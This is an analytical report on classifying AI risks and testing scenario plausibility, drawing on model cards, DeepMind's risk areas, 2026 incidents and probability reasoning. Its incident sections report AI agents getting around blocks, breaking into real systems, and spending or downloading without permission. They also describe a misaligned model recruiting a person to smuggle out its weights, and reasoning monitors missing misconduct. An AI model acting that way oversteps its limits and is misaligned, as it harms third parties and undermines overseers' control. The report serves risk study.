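Comparing lists from different groups can also show whether a cell is empty because of who was asked. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a short document describing what a model does and where it may fail. They compared the risks in these cards with the 967 risks in an earlier version of the Repository and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

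| Kind of harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Most of what developers write concerns bias and offensive content (44 percent) or technical failures (37 percent). These two categories also make up about half of the recorded incidents (27 and 24 percent), so developers are worrying about real problems.

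Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. For malicious use, the evidence is fairly strong for developers but weaker for researchers, since 17 percent is not far below 22. The comparison is also difficult to interpret because a list needs to mention fraud only once, however many people criminals defraud, so fraud's share of a list need not match its share of incidents. Every kind of harm in the table appears in all three sources, so none of the cells is empty and the differences are in emphasis.

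The low figures for social and economic harm among the incidents are not reassuring either, because, as Rao and colleagues point out, such harms take a long time to develop and rarely make the news as single events. The cell may be thin because the harms researchers describe have not happened yet or because reporters do not recognise them as incidents.

The developers' figures also partly reflect copying. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, about 85 percent contained nothing substantive in it, usually because the developer had left the standard template unchanged. Of all the risk sections, 96 percent were exact duplicates. Rao and colleagues counted repeated risks in their comparison, so a risk in a paragraph that thousands of developers pasted from a popular model counts far more than one that a single developer thought of. A risk may be missing because whoever wrote the original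 paragraph left it out and nobody who copied the text added it.

In some cases developers noticed the danger but described it differently. One catalog entry, for a text-to-video model, lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues criticise this as too vague to help anyone prevent harm, and connect it with incidents such as the deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The developer recorded the feature that makes this kind of fraud possible but did not mention fraud, so an analyst who searched the catalog for fraud would miss the entry and might conclude that nobody had thought of the risk.

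## What lies between accident and misuse?

Many AI risks are partly accident and partly misuse. A hybrid cell cuts across familiar categories like these. A single event can have a mixed value on some dimension, as when a company knowingly risks a harm it does not want, or when a person and an AI system are jointly responsible. One category can also lead to another over time. An accident might expose a model that criminals then misuse, or a criminal's misuse might set off behaviour that the criminal did not want.

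Crossing dimensions easily covers mixed values, as long as the analyst has included those values, but it misses sequences of events because each cell describes one event and leaves out what came before.

### Mixed values

The smallest field of AI risks crosses actor, intent and timing, with two values each, and none of its eight cells covers a mixed case. Adding "human and AI together" as an actor and "knowingly risked" as an intent gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells, and all ten new cells cover mixed cases. In the illustrative field, 72 of the 216 cells already include "harm knowingly risked".

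Joint responsibility is harder to record because a cell has only one value for intent, and a person and an AI system that cause a harm together may have different intentions. For example, an engineer could carelessly leave open a connection that an AI system then knowingly exploits. The simplest solution is to give each party its own intent dimension with four values: intended, knowingly risked, unforeseen, and not involved. This produces 16 combinations, or 15 without the one in which neither party is involved. Both parties contribute to the harm in nine of them.

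The AI Risk Repository gives little idea of how common joint responsibility is. About a fifth of its coded risks list the entity as "other", but Slattery and colleagues use that value for any risk with some other cause or an ambiguous one. That share also excludes joint cases whose original authors named only the party most responsible.

### Sequences

If a researcher leaves a dangerous unreleased model on an unsecured server and criminals find it, the researcher's mistake belongs in the cell for unintentional harm by a human before deployment. The worst damage comes later, when the criminals use the model on purpose, and that belongs in a different cell. An analyst who chooses only one cell leaves out either the mistake or the misuse.

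Misuse can also lead to misalignment. Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to steal from a bank, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers because it needs more computing power. The thief intended the theft but had no interest in the hospital. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes another route, in which somebody deliberately corrupts a model's training process. Koessler and Schuett note that the source of a risk can have sources of its own, so it often makes sense to assess the source as a risk too.

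To find sequences, the analyst has to include the order of events in the field. The most thorough way is to treat each risk as an ordered pair of cells, one for the first event and one for the event it makes possible. Eight cells give 64 pairs, which is manageable, but 216 cells give 46,656 pairs, which would take about 778 hours to read at one minute each.

A quicker way is to add one dimension, "what made this possible?", with four values: nothing in particular, an accident, misuse, or an AI system acting against its instructions. This gives 216 × 4 = 864 cells, or about 14 hours of reading. The analyst loses most of the detail about the first event but still has to ask whether there was one. Chin's "order" dimension is similar, but it records only whether a harm follows from an earlier effect of AI, not what that effect was.

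### Google DeepMind's four areas

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan divides severe risks into four areas. Shah and colleagues chose the areas so that the risks in each would call for similar precautions.

| Area | What happens | What drives the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI system to do something harmful, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI system is an adversary |
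| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not prevent the harm | Incentives and culture |

Crossing dimensions helps to locate the overlap and the gap that Shah and colleagues acknowledge in this scheme. Leaving aside structural risks, the areas depend on two yes-or-no questions:

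| | The AI system is not an adversary | The AI system is an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **The user is not an adversary** | Mistakes | Misalignment |
| **The user is an adversary** | Misuse | No name |

In Shah and colleagues' example of a mixture, which falls in the unnamed cell, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

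The four areas don't clearly cover harm that an AI developer intends. Misuse and misalignment both involve harm "against the intent of the developer", so neither includes a developer deliberately using its own model to do harm. Such harm isn't a mistake by the AI system, and it isn't structural if a different decision by the developer would have prevented it. Of the 216 cells in the field, 18 describe harm of this kind, including the one in which executives use an unreleased model to manipulate the stock market. The omission is understandable in a developer's plan for its own conduct, but an analyst who used the four areas as a general list of risks would miss these risks.

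For risks that combine categories, Shah and colleagues expect that developers can mostly rely on the safeguards for each category, although they leave room for future work on safeguards specific to a combination. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is more pessimistic and argues that connections between categories help explain why isolated safety measures are often insufficient. The two views are compatible, since a developer who uses the safeguards for each category involved is not relying on an isolated measure. They may still differ on how often the combined safeguards would fail.

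### Does the hybrid need its own safeguard?

An analyst can test the expectation one hybrid at a time. They list the safeguards for each parent category, assume all are in place, and ask whether the harm could still happen. If it could, the hybrid needs a safeguard that is on neither list, and it deserves separate study.

The case of the model on the unsecured server requires no new measures, because ordinary security would prevent the researcher's mistake and also keep out criminals who tried to steal the model without anyone's help.

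An AI system that recruits a malicious person is harder to guard against. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a misaligned model might help anyway. They also rely on staff to notice and report a misaligned model, but a malicious employee might keep quiet. The model and the employee can therefore each disable some of the safeguards against the other. Safeguards that don't depend on the honesty of either would remain, such as requiring several people to approve any access to the weights. Shah and colleagues already recommend limiting how many people can access the weights on their own, so their expectation roughly holds here, but only after the analyst has ruled out the safeguards that would fail.

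An analyst who combined the usual safeguards against accidents and misuse would not arrive at the ones needed for harm that someone knowingly risks. Testing prevents accidents by revealing dangers that people have overlooked, but a company that knowingly takes a risk has already seen the danger. Checks for malicious users would not help either, because there are none to find. The company needs a reason to stop, such as liability for the damage, or somebody outside it with the power to refuse permission. Shah and colleagues would probably agree that such measures are needed, since they regard technical work as only half of what is needed and effective governance as the other half.

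Once the thief's agent is running, other people would also need a way to find it and shut it down without the thief's help. Safeguards against accidents rely on an operator who wants to shut down a faulty system, but the thief may be unable to do so or unwilling to come forward. Safeguards against misuse are meant to deny the thief access or, failing that, to catch the thief, but an arrest would not stop the agent.

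### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

It is easy to invent examples that pass or fail such a test. The events of 2026 are a better check, although none came close to the severe harm that Shah and colleagues have in mind.

To test how well its Claude models can break into computers, Anthropic hides a secret on a practice machine and tells the model to retrieve it. In four of these exercises, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. The models then broke into real organisations' systems, as Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

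The actor in all four cases is a human and an AI system together. The human part was unforeseen, because nobody meant to connect the tests to the internet. The models acted without approval of each step, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours. The models' intent varies much more across the cases.

| Model | What it did | Intent of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation | Probably knowingly risked |
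| An internal research model | Checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped on discovering the error | Unforeseen, at least at first |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise | Intended, on the assumption that it had permission |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unclear |

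The case in the row for Claude Opus 4.7 is hard to classify by intent. The model set out to break into a real company, so the intrusion was an expected result of pursuing its goal. But the model reasoned as if the intrusion was authorised, and it attacked significantly less often when researchers reran parts of the test with clues that it was not. An intent dimension has no category for someone who deliberately does something harmful while mistakenly believing it is allowed.

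In July, Anthropic called the three incidents it then knew about closer to operational failures, which would make them accidents. By September it had concluded that they also involved misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. Part of the evidence came from rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A field that recorded human and AI intent separately could have held both explanations from the start, and the investigation would have changed only the entry for the AI's intent.

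Another incident helps to separate the two causes because it involved no misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Human choices still contributed, however, because in both settings the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models.

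In DeepMind's scheme, the Mythos 5 incident could be misalignment or a mistake, depending on whether the model knew it was doing harm. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include a bias the model learned in training. On that reading, the incident is probably misalignment even if the model's reasoning about a simulation was sincere.

Most of the evidence on prevention supports their expectation. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Its newer monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. The ordinary remedy for either the human error or the AI's recklessness would probably have been enough on its own.

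Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The false instructions had made that conclusion easier to defend, so a human error may have weakened a safeguard against misalignment.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had also never combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Neither an engineer checking the network nor a researcher testing the model in a properly sealed environment would find out how a model behaves when the network is misconfigured. Anthropic has now added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its tests. In a replication of this kind, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models.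 Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world because the replication is a simulation. Even so, this is a clear case of a hybrid that needed its own test, although ordinary safeguards could have prevented the harm.

### The Medicare portal

An AI system can also cause trouble without any configuration error. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The model ran into repeated blocks, got around them, and accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave this account in *Press conference* (2026) and said investigators had found no evidence of harm to any individual.

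The actor is an AI system that OpenAI was running, and it acted without anyone approving each step. OpenAI's intent is harder to classify. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, a company spokesperson said its models "took actions we did not intend". That rules out harm intended by OpenAI, but leaves open whether OpenAI knowingly risked the harm or did not foresee it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Somebody decided to run it on the live internet in that state, and whether this was reckless depends on what OpenAI knew about the model in June.

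The agent's persistence after repeated refusals suggests that it knowingly risked doing something forbidden, but this is indirect evidence. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two other incidents from the same month for which OpenAI has published more about the model's reasoning. One model questioned several times whether it was acting ethically, then downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another questioned whether it could spend money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and made a payment.

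Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what produced an AI system's behaviour, so these cases are weaker evidence that a system knowingly risked harm than they appear. In July, Anthropic made the mistake of basing strong claims solely on what Claude had written about a simulation, and later regretted it.

"Accident" is an awkward label for the Medicare breach because nothing broke down and the agent found the statistics it was looking for. "Misuse" fits even less well, since nobody told the agent to break in. "Misalignment" fits best, but it describes only the agent and leaves out OpenAI's decision to run it without the usual safeguards.

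OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved how it grades their conduct, and extended its monitoring. These are familiar safeguards against accidents or misalignment. OpenAI also had to tell the victim about the breach, which is a less familiar problem. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, but the company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had not noticed the intrusion itself, and that Albanese promised investigators would find out why.

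Classification may affect how quickly victims hear about such incidents. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated a July breach of Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, but treated its models' activity on a wiki as misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged that this distinction was getting harder to maintain, and that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment. The delay in the Medicare case had other causes too, since OpenAI found the breach only by searching back through billions of runs. But a duty to warn the owner of any system an AI agent breaks into, however the developer classifies the incident, would remove one possible reason for delay.

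### The Binance theft

In the Binance case, somebody clearly intended the harm. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange after a series of steps that Binance traced back to June. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. In June, an engineer downloaded an AI coding tool that someone had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets.
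2. In September, a second engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded malicious code.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the computers of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used one of those computers to carry out the theft.

Only the intent is easy to label. The actor label depends on who was responsible. The FBI blamed a hacking group sponsored by North Korea, which would make the actor a state, but North Korea rejected the accusation. If the attackers were ordinary criminals, the actor would be "other organisation".

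Autonomy is even less certain. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among several methods. That phrase could describe a tool that answered the attackers' questions, one that took steps they approved, or one that worked mostly by itself, and each of these belongs in a different cell.

The theft was a sequence of four steps as well as a misuse. The attackers depended on one engineer's mistake in June and another engineer's in September, so a single cell for "intentional harm by a human" leaves out the points at which Binance might have stopped them. An ordered pair of cells would cover only two of the four steps. Allowing four steps in the smallest field would give 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences, most of them pointless, so an analyst would do better to write out the steps of a promising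 scenario than to list every sequence in advance.

DeepMind's definition of misuse fits the third step, since someone gave an AI system harmful instructions against the wishes of the company that ran it. But some of the usual safeguards against misuse would have helped little. For example, a developer can restrict a powerful model to vetted users, but the attackers were working from the computer of an employee Binance already trusted.

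A more promising safeguard comes from the precautions against misalignment. Shah and colleagues advise developers to treat an AI system as an untrusted insider and limit what it can access. The same limits could protect a company when the system is working properly but its user is an impostor. Binance has rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls since the theft. No new safeguard seems necessary, but a company that classified the theft as misuse and consulted only the precautions for misuse might overlook this one.

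### Are hybrids just poor definitions?

A sceptic could reply that all these cases look mixed only because the categories are vague. Koessler and Schuett, for example, distinguish misuse from accidents by whether humans intend to cause harm. Applied strictly, that rule makes the Binance theft misuse and the other incidents accidents, leaving no hybrids. On this view, analysts should clarify their definitions before they add cells.

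Sharper definitions would make incidents easier to count, but the strict rule puts three different problems under "accident": a model that misreads its surroundings, a model that ignores signs of danger, and a company that runs an unsafe agent because it wants the results. Better instruments might help the first model, the second needs different training, and the company needs supervision or a financial reason to behave differently.

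Legal responsibility also differs between cases that look alike to the victim. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, considered the relevant computer offences after the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July. Prosecutors have to prove, among other things, that a person intended the unauthorised access or modification, which could be difficult if an AI model acted on its own. The same access to the Medicare portal's files would have been much easier to prosecute if an OpenAI employee had ordered the agent to break in. As it was, Albanese had to seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

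The sceptic is right about some hybrids. If a clearer definition puts a case in one category without changing who is responsible or how to prevent it, the analyst should use that definition and drop the extra cell. For instance, someone whose only job is to secure a laboratory's servers can file an exposed model under security, whether a careless researcher left it open or a thief broke in.

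## How can we tell whether a generated scenario is plausible?

After placing a scenario in a cell, an analyst still has to decide whether it could happen. A scenario is plausible if a chain of causes leads to the harm and every step in the chain is possible given what people know. This test is stricter than the consistency check, which only rules out contradictions between values, but it doesn't require the scenario to be likely.

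For example, the definitions allow a scenario in which an individual does global harm with an AI system that acts without approval, so the combination is consistent. It becomes plausible once somebody can explain how it would happen and defend each step. To call it probable, they would also need a good reason to expect it within a stated period, such as the next five years.

Johansen cites three criteria for a good scenario from the planning expert Kees van der Heijden. The scenario's assumptions must not contradict one another (consistency), its causes and effects must connect logically (plausibility), and it must contain enough good information to serve its purpose (relevance). The criteria do not include likelihood. A story in which AI causes "some kind of disruption" at a hospital might be consistent and plausible, but it would not be relevant, because it is too vague for the hospital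 to prepare for.

Johansen also warns that planners who insist on a clear causal chain may exclude the worst events. Wars, for example, don't follow step by step from visible trends, and a small conflict can escalate quickly as each side reacts to the other. Analysts testing plausibility should therefore look for a possible path to the harm, whether or not current trends lead there. If they can't find one, they should record that, with the date, and keep the cell, because somebody else may find a path later.

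### Five questions

A practical test consists of five questions, asked in this order:

1. Who would act, and do they have a motive and the means?
2. What steps lead from the source of danger to the harm?
3. What precedent or known mechanism supports each step?
4. Which defence would have to fail?
5. What observation would rule the scenario out?

Checking for a motive before looking for precedents saves work, because an analyst who cannot name anyone with a reason to act can skip the search. If nobody wants the harm, the motive is the reason someone takes the action that leads to it, such as profit.

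The third question covers every step because a strong case for one step can make a whole story look sound. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster does not show that it could kill everyone, since people live in many places and some could adapt. The paper traces the steps on possible paths to extinction, and the barriers between them, without describing methods for causing harm. An analyst can answer all five questions in the same way.

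The fifth question is meant to rule out stories that no evidence could count against. If an analyst believes that an AI system is secretly manipulating elections and treats the lack of any trace as proof of its skill, no investigation could change their mind.

### A popular trading agent

One of the 216 cells combines an individual, a knowingly taken risk of harm, an AI acting without approval, national scale, and the period after release. Here is an invented scenario that fits it.

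A programmer in a small country publishes an AI agent that trades shares for its users without asking them first. The programmer earns a commission on every trade. During a minor dip in the market, the programmer notices that copies of the agent all sell at about the same time. Fixing this would mean switching the agent off for months, so the programmer leaves it running. A year later, bad economic news makes thousands of copies sell within minutes, and share prices collapse.

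The motive is the commission. The means are the program, which one person can write and publish, and enough users to move a national market. Suppose the country's exchange handles €500 million of trades in an eight-hour day, or about €10 million every ten minutes. If 20,000 users each have €5,000 in shares, their agents could try to sell €100 million in ten minutes, about ten times the normal volume, and there might not be enough buyers. On an exchange a thousand times larger, the programmer would need 20 million users for the same effect, so the scenario is much more plausible for a small market.

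An analyst can borrow the steps from the pathway models that Chin drew for six catastrophic risks. Each starts with a hazard (a potential source of harm), which leads to an event and then to a consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is an AI model that is good at hacking, the event is an attack, and one consequence is damage to critical infrastructure. Chin then adds the intermediate steps in a flowchart, which shows where somebody could intervene.

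In the trading scenario, the hazard is an unsupervised agent whose copies react alike, the event is the mass sale, and the consequence is the loss to savers. The full path has five steps:

| Step | Precedent or mechanism | Defence that would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of people let the agent manage their savings | Copying software costs almost nothing | Brokers can restrict automated accounts |
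| The programmer sees the danger and leaves the agent running | Uber's engineers switched off an emergency brake under commercial pressure | A regulator could notice the pattern and intervene |
| Bad news makes the copies sell within minutes | Copies of one program tend to react alike to the same news | The agent could have a limit on how fast it sells |
| Other traders' software also sells, and prices collapse | The flash crash of 2010 | The exchange can suspend trading |
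| Savers across the country suffer lasting losses | Anyone who sells at the bottom misses the recovery | The exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices |

The flash crash is good evidence for the fourth step. According to Chin, investigators found that a single large order for futures contracts, followed by sales from high-frequency trading algorithms, set off the fall. But prices recovered within half an hour, so the crash is much weaker evidence for lasting losses.

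Precedents often support only part of a path. Chin's precedent for a sudden AI takeover is the Chilean military coup of 1973, in which a powerful group inside the state prepared in secret and seized control quickly. The coup shows that an established government can fall this way, but because humans carried out all of it, as Chin acknowledges, it does not show that an AI system could organise a coup.

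The most important defence in the trading scenario is the exchange's power to suspend trading, because it does not depend on the programmer. The harm could reach national scale only if the suspension came too late or the agents started selling again afterwards.

We could rule out this version of the scenario, at least for now, if brokers' records showed that no single agent manages more than a tiny share of the country's trading. We could also rule it out if the exchange replayed past orders with a sudden mass sale added and found that its automatic halts always stopped the fall early.

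The scenario passes the test for a small market, but only with modest damage. If the users sold at an average of 20 percent below the normal price, they would lose €20 million in total, or €1,000 each. A banking crisis would require further steps, and the flash crash is not evidence for any of them.

Some of Chin's pathways would be hard to test this way. For conflict caused by a race between countries to develop AI, Chin writes that any event could trigger the harm. This may be true, but an analyst who doesn't know the event cannot look for a precedent or a defence. Chin also gives only one path per risk and assigns no probabilities, so the models are best read as examples of how a harm could happen.

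### Starting from the catastrophe

The trading scenario started with a programmer and worked forwards, and working forwards tends to lead to familiar outcomes. Johansen describes an alternative from the scenario researchers George Wright and Paul Goodwin, which is to assume that a rare and very damaging event has already happened and then work out what must have been true beforehand. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends working in both directions, because the backward search can reveal paths that the forward one missed.

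Suppose the stock exchange has been closed for a week and people cannot sell shares to pay their bills. Trading suspensions are usually much shorter, so something must be preventing the exchange from reopening. Perhaps the agents would start selling again as soon as it reopened, and nobody can switch them off because the copies run on users' own computers and the programmer has disappeared. This explanation was not in the forward version, and it suggests a defence that was missing from the table: a way to shut down every copy without the programmer's help.

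Working backwards can also mislead, because someone who has assumed a catastrophe will usually find some route to it, however strained. They should therefore ask the same five questions about each condition they find as they would about a step in a forward path.

### Multiplying the steps

A plausible scenario can still be extremely unlikely. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear power plants and spacecraft, in which assessors estimate each step separately and then combine the estimates. They give a simplified formula:

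P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

Here is how it might work for the trading agent over one year, with invented numbers:

- The chance that an agent exists which is good enough for thousands of people to trust it with their savings is 0.8.
- If it exists, the chance that its maker sees the danger and leaves it running is 0.1.
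- If so, the chance of a national market collapse is 0.05.

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 1 in 250

"Misused" only loosely describes leaving a risky product running, and for a pure accident the analyst would have to replace the middle term. But the method works for any sequence of steps.

The calculation also shows where better information would help most. Raising the first number from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the result only from 0.004 to 0.0045. If the exchange's automatic halts were unreliable and the last number rose to 0.2, the result would be 0.016, four times the original. The analyst should therefore study the halts before the agent. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly advise assessors to look for the step that most limits the path.

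The answer is much less exact than it looks. If the two smaller numbers could each be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 1 in 2,250 to 1 in 28, so Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood. The top band covers odds between 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, and the bottom covers anything rarer than about one in a trillion.

A more serious error is to treat the steps as unrelated. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that the agents all sell at once and a 10 percent chance that other traders stop buying. Multiplying these gives a 1 percent chance of both. But both are most likely during a panic, so if the agents sell, the chance that other traders stop buying might be 60 percent. The correct result would then be 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent. The formula avoids this error only if we estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

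The chance of a collapse also depends on how many popular trading agents are in use. Once one is in use, the first number becomes 1, so the chance that it causes a collapse within a year is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent. With ten such agents, the chance that at least one causes a collapse within a year would be about 5 percent, if their makers' decisions and the resulting harms were independent.

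When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues take the highest estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. This is sensible for a single safety decision, but the result is a cautious upper estimate rather than the team's best guess. Their spreadsheet tool was still in early user testing when they described it, so nobody yet knew how well its estimates matched events.

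### The conjunction fallacy

People often judge a story more probable when it contains more detail, although every added detail can only make it less probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The rule it breaks is that A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In their best-known problem, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable. Yet 85 percent of 142 participants chose it, according to *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment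 'Errors'* (2009).

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to how well each description fits Linda. She sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description resemble her more. Statistical training did not remove the mistake. Their main study included students with no background in statistics, graduate students who had taken at least one course, and doctoral students who had taken several advanced ones. On average, all three groups ranked the combination above its less likely part, on both problems and with both ways of asking.

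Another cause is that specific things are easier to bring to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked others about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every word in the first group also belongs to the second. Similarly, a programmer with a trading agent is easier to picture than "an individual causes national harm".

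Professional forecasters make this mistake too. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, describes an experiment in which one group of analysts judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities. A common objection to the Linda problem is that people may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". This experiment avoids that objection because each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

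*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) notes that most combinations do not produce the conjunction fallacy, and that Tversky and Kahneman designed the Linda problem to produce it. The fallacy is most common when one part of a combination seems much more likely than the other. AI scenarios often have this form because they join something familiar, such as a person ignoring a warning, to something that has never happened. Experts can also commit the fallacy, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018).

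This creates a problem for the five questions, which require an analyst to add an actor, a motive and a series of steps. A scenario that passes the test will be more convincing than a vague one, even though it is less probable. The analyst should use the detailed version to check whether the harm is possible, then remove every detail the harm does not depend on before anyone estimates the scenario's probability. For the trading agent, the short version would be "software published by one person causes a national market collapse within a year", which leaves out the commission and the earlier dip. It also helps to ask how many times this would happen in 1,000 such years, because people make the mistake less often when they think in frequencies.

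### Splitting an event into parts

Dividing a danger into many scenarios can also inflate estimates of its total probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler found that people judge an event more probable when its description lists the ways it could happen. When there are more than two possibilities, the probabilities people give the parts tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole.

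Suppose an expert puts the chance that an individual's AI agent will cause national harm next year at 3 percent. An analyst then asks separately about eight ways it could happen, and the expert gives each one 1 percent. If no two of them can happen together, their chances add up to 8 percent, so at least one of the expert's answers is wrong. The list may have reminded the expert of possibilities they had forgotten, in which case the higher figure is better. Or the expert may have been reluctant to give any item less than 1 percent.

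This effect is hard to avoid when there are many cells. An analyst who gave each of 216 cells a 1 percent chance would be predicting, perhaps without noticing, that about two of them would occur. An easy way to catch such errors is to add up the estimates and compare the total with an overall judgement or with the record of past incidents.

Listing the alternatives has the opposite effect. If an exchange describes five ways it could stop a crash, the crash will seem less likely than if it says only that it has safeguards. A company could therefore make a risk look small by itemising its defences, just as a campaigner could make it look large by itemising the failures. An analyst should list both in similar detail. Tversky and Koehler also found that the combined estimates for the parts exceed the estimate for the whole by less when people judge frequencies rather than the probability of a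 single case, which is another reason to ask for frequencies.

### Why an unlikely story does not dismiss its cell

The rule behind the Linda problem also applies to cells. A story is one of the ways in which its cell can occur, so the cell is at least as probable as any story in it:

P(cell) ≥ P(any one story in the cell)

The cell with the trading agent also contains other stories. In one, a programmer publishes an agent that files objections to users' tax bills, knowing that it could swamp the tax office and delay refunds across the country. If this story has a probability of 0.01 and the trading story 0.004, the chance that at least one of them happens is between 0.01 and 0.014. If the cell contained twenty stories, each with a probability of 0.004, and no two could happen together, the chance that one of them happens would be 0.08.

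Showing that the stock exchange can stop any crash would therefore rule out the trading story but not the tax story. To dismiss the whole cell, a critic needs a reason that rules out every story in it. For instance, if developers could reliably switch off any agent running on their models within seconds, most of the stories in this cell would become much less likely, though this wouldn't stop agents running on users' own computers.

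This rule can also mislead people who want to take a cell seriously. A cell may be probable only because it includes many minor harms, and adding impossible stories doesn't make it more probable. The analyst still needs at least one story that passes the test and describes serious damage.

The method of Wisakanto and colleagues partly obscures the difference between a single scenario and the cell it belongs to. When several scenarios involve the same group of AI system features, their summary shows the highest risk level among them. This keeps the worst scenario visible, but a group with twenty moderate scenarios scores no higher than a group with one moderate scenario.

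### Separating the storytellers from the estimators

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that good estimates of AI risk need both detailed stories and numbers, and that different people should produce them. Their starting point is that analysts don't have a full list of the events that need probabilities. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

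In their proposal, an organisation writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe that has not been imagined before and passes it to insurance underwriters. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do. The organisation combines these figures with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result and starts on another account.

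The calculation behind the proposal is fairly simple. The expected yearly loss from an event is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss. With the invented figures for the trading agent, this is 0.004 × €20 million = €80,000. An analyst who never speculates might still think of the event by chance. If that chance is π, Carpenter and colleagues calculate the analyst's error as:

(π − 1) × frequency × average loss

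With π = 0.25, the error is −€60,000, so the analyst misses three-quarters of the expected loss. But the formula measures this error against the speculators' own estimate, which may be wrong. When Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the estimated losses, they first assume that the mistakes average zero. We can therefore use the formula to calculate how much speculation adds if the estimates are sound, but not to check whether they are sound.

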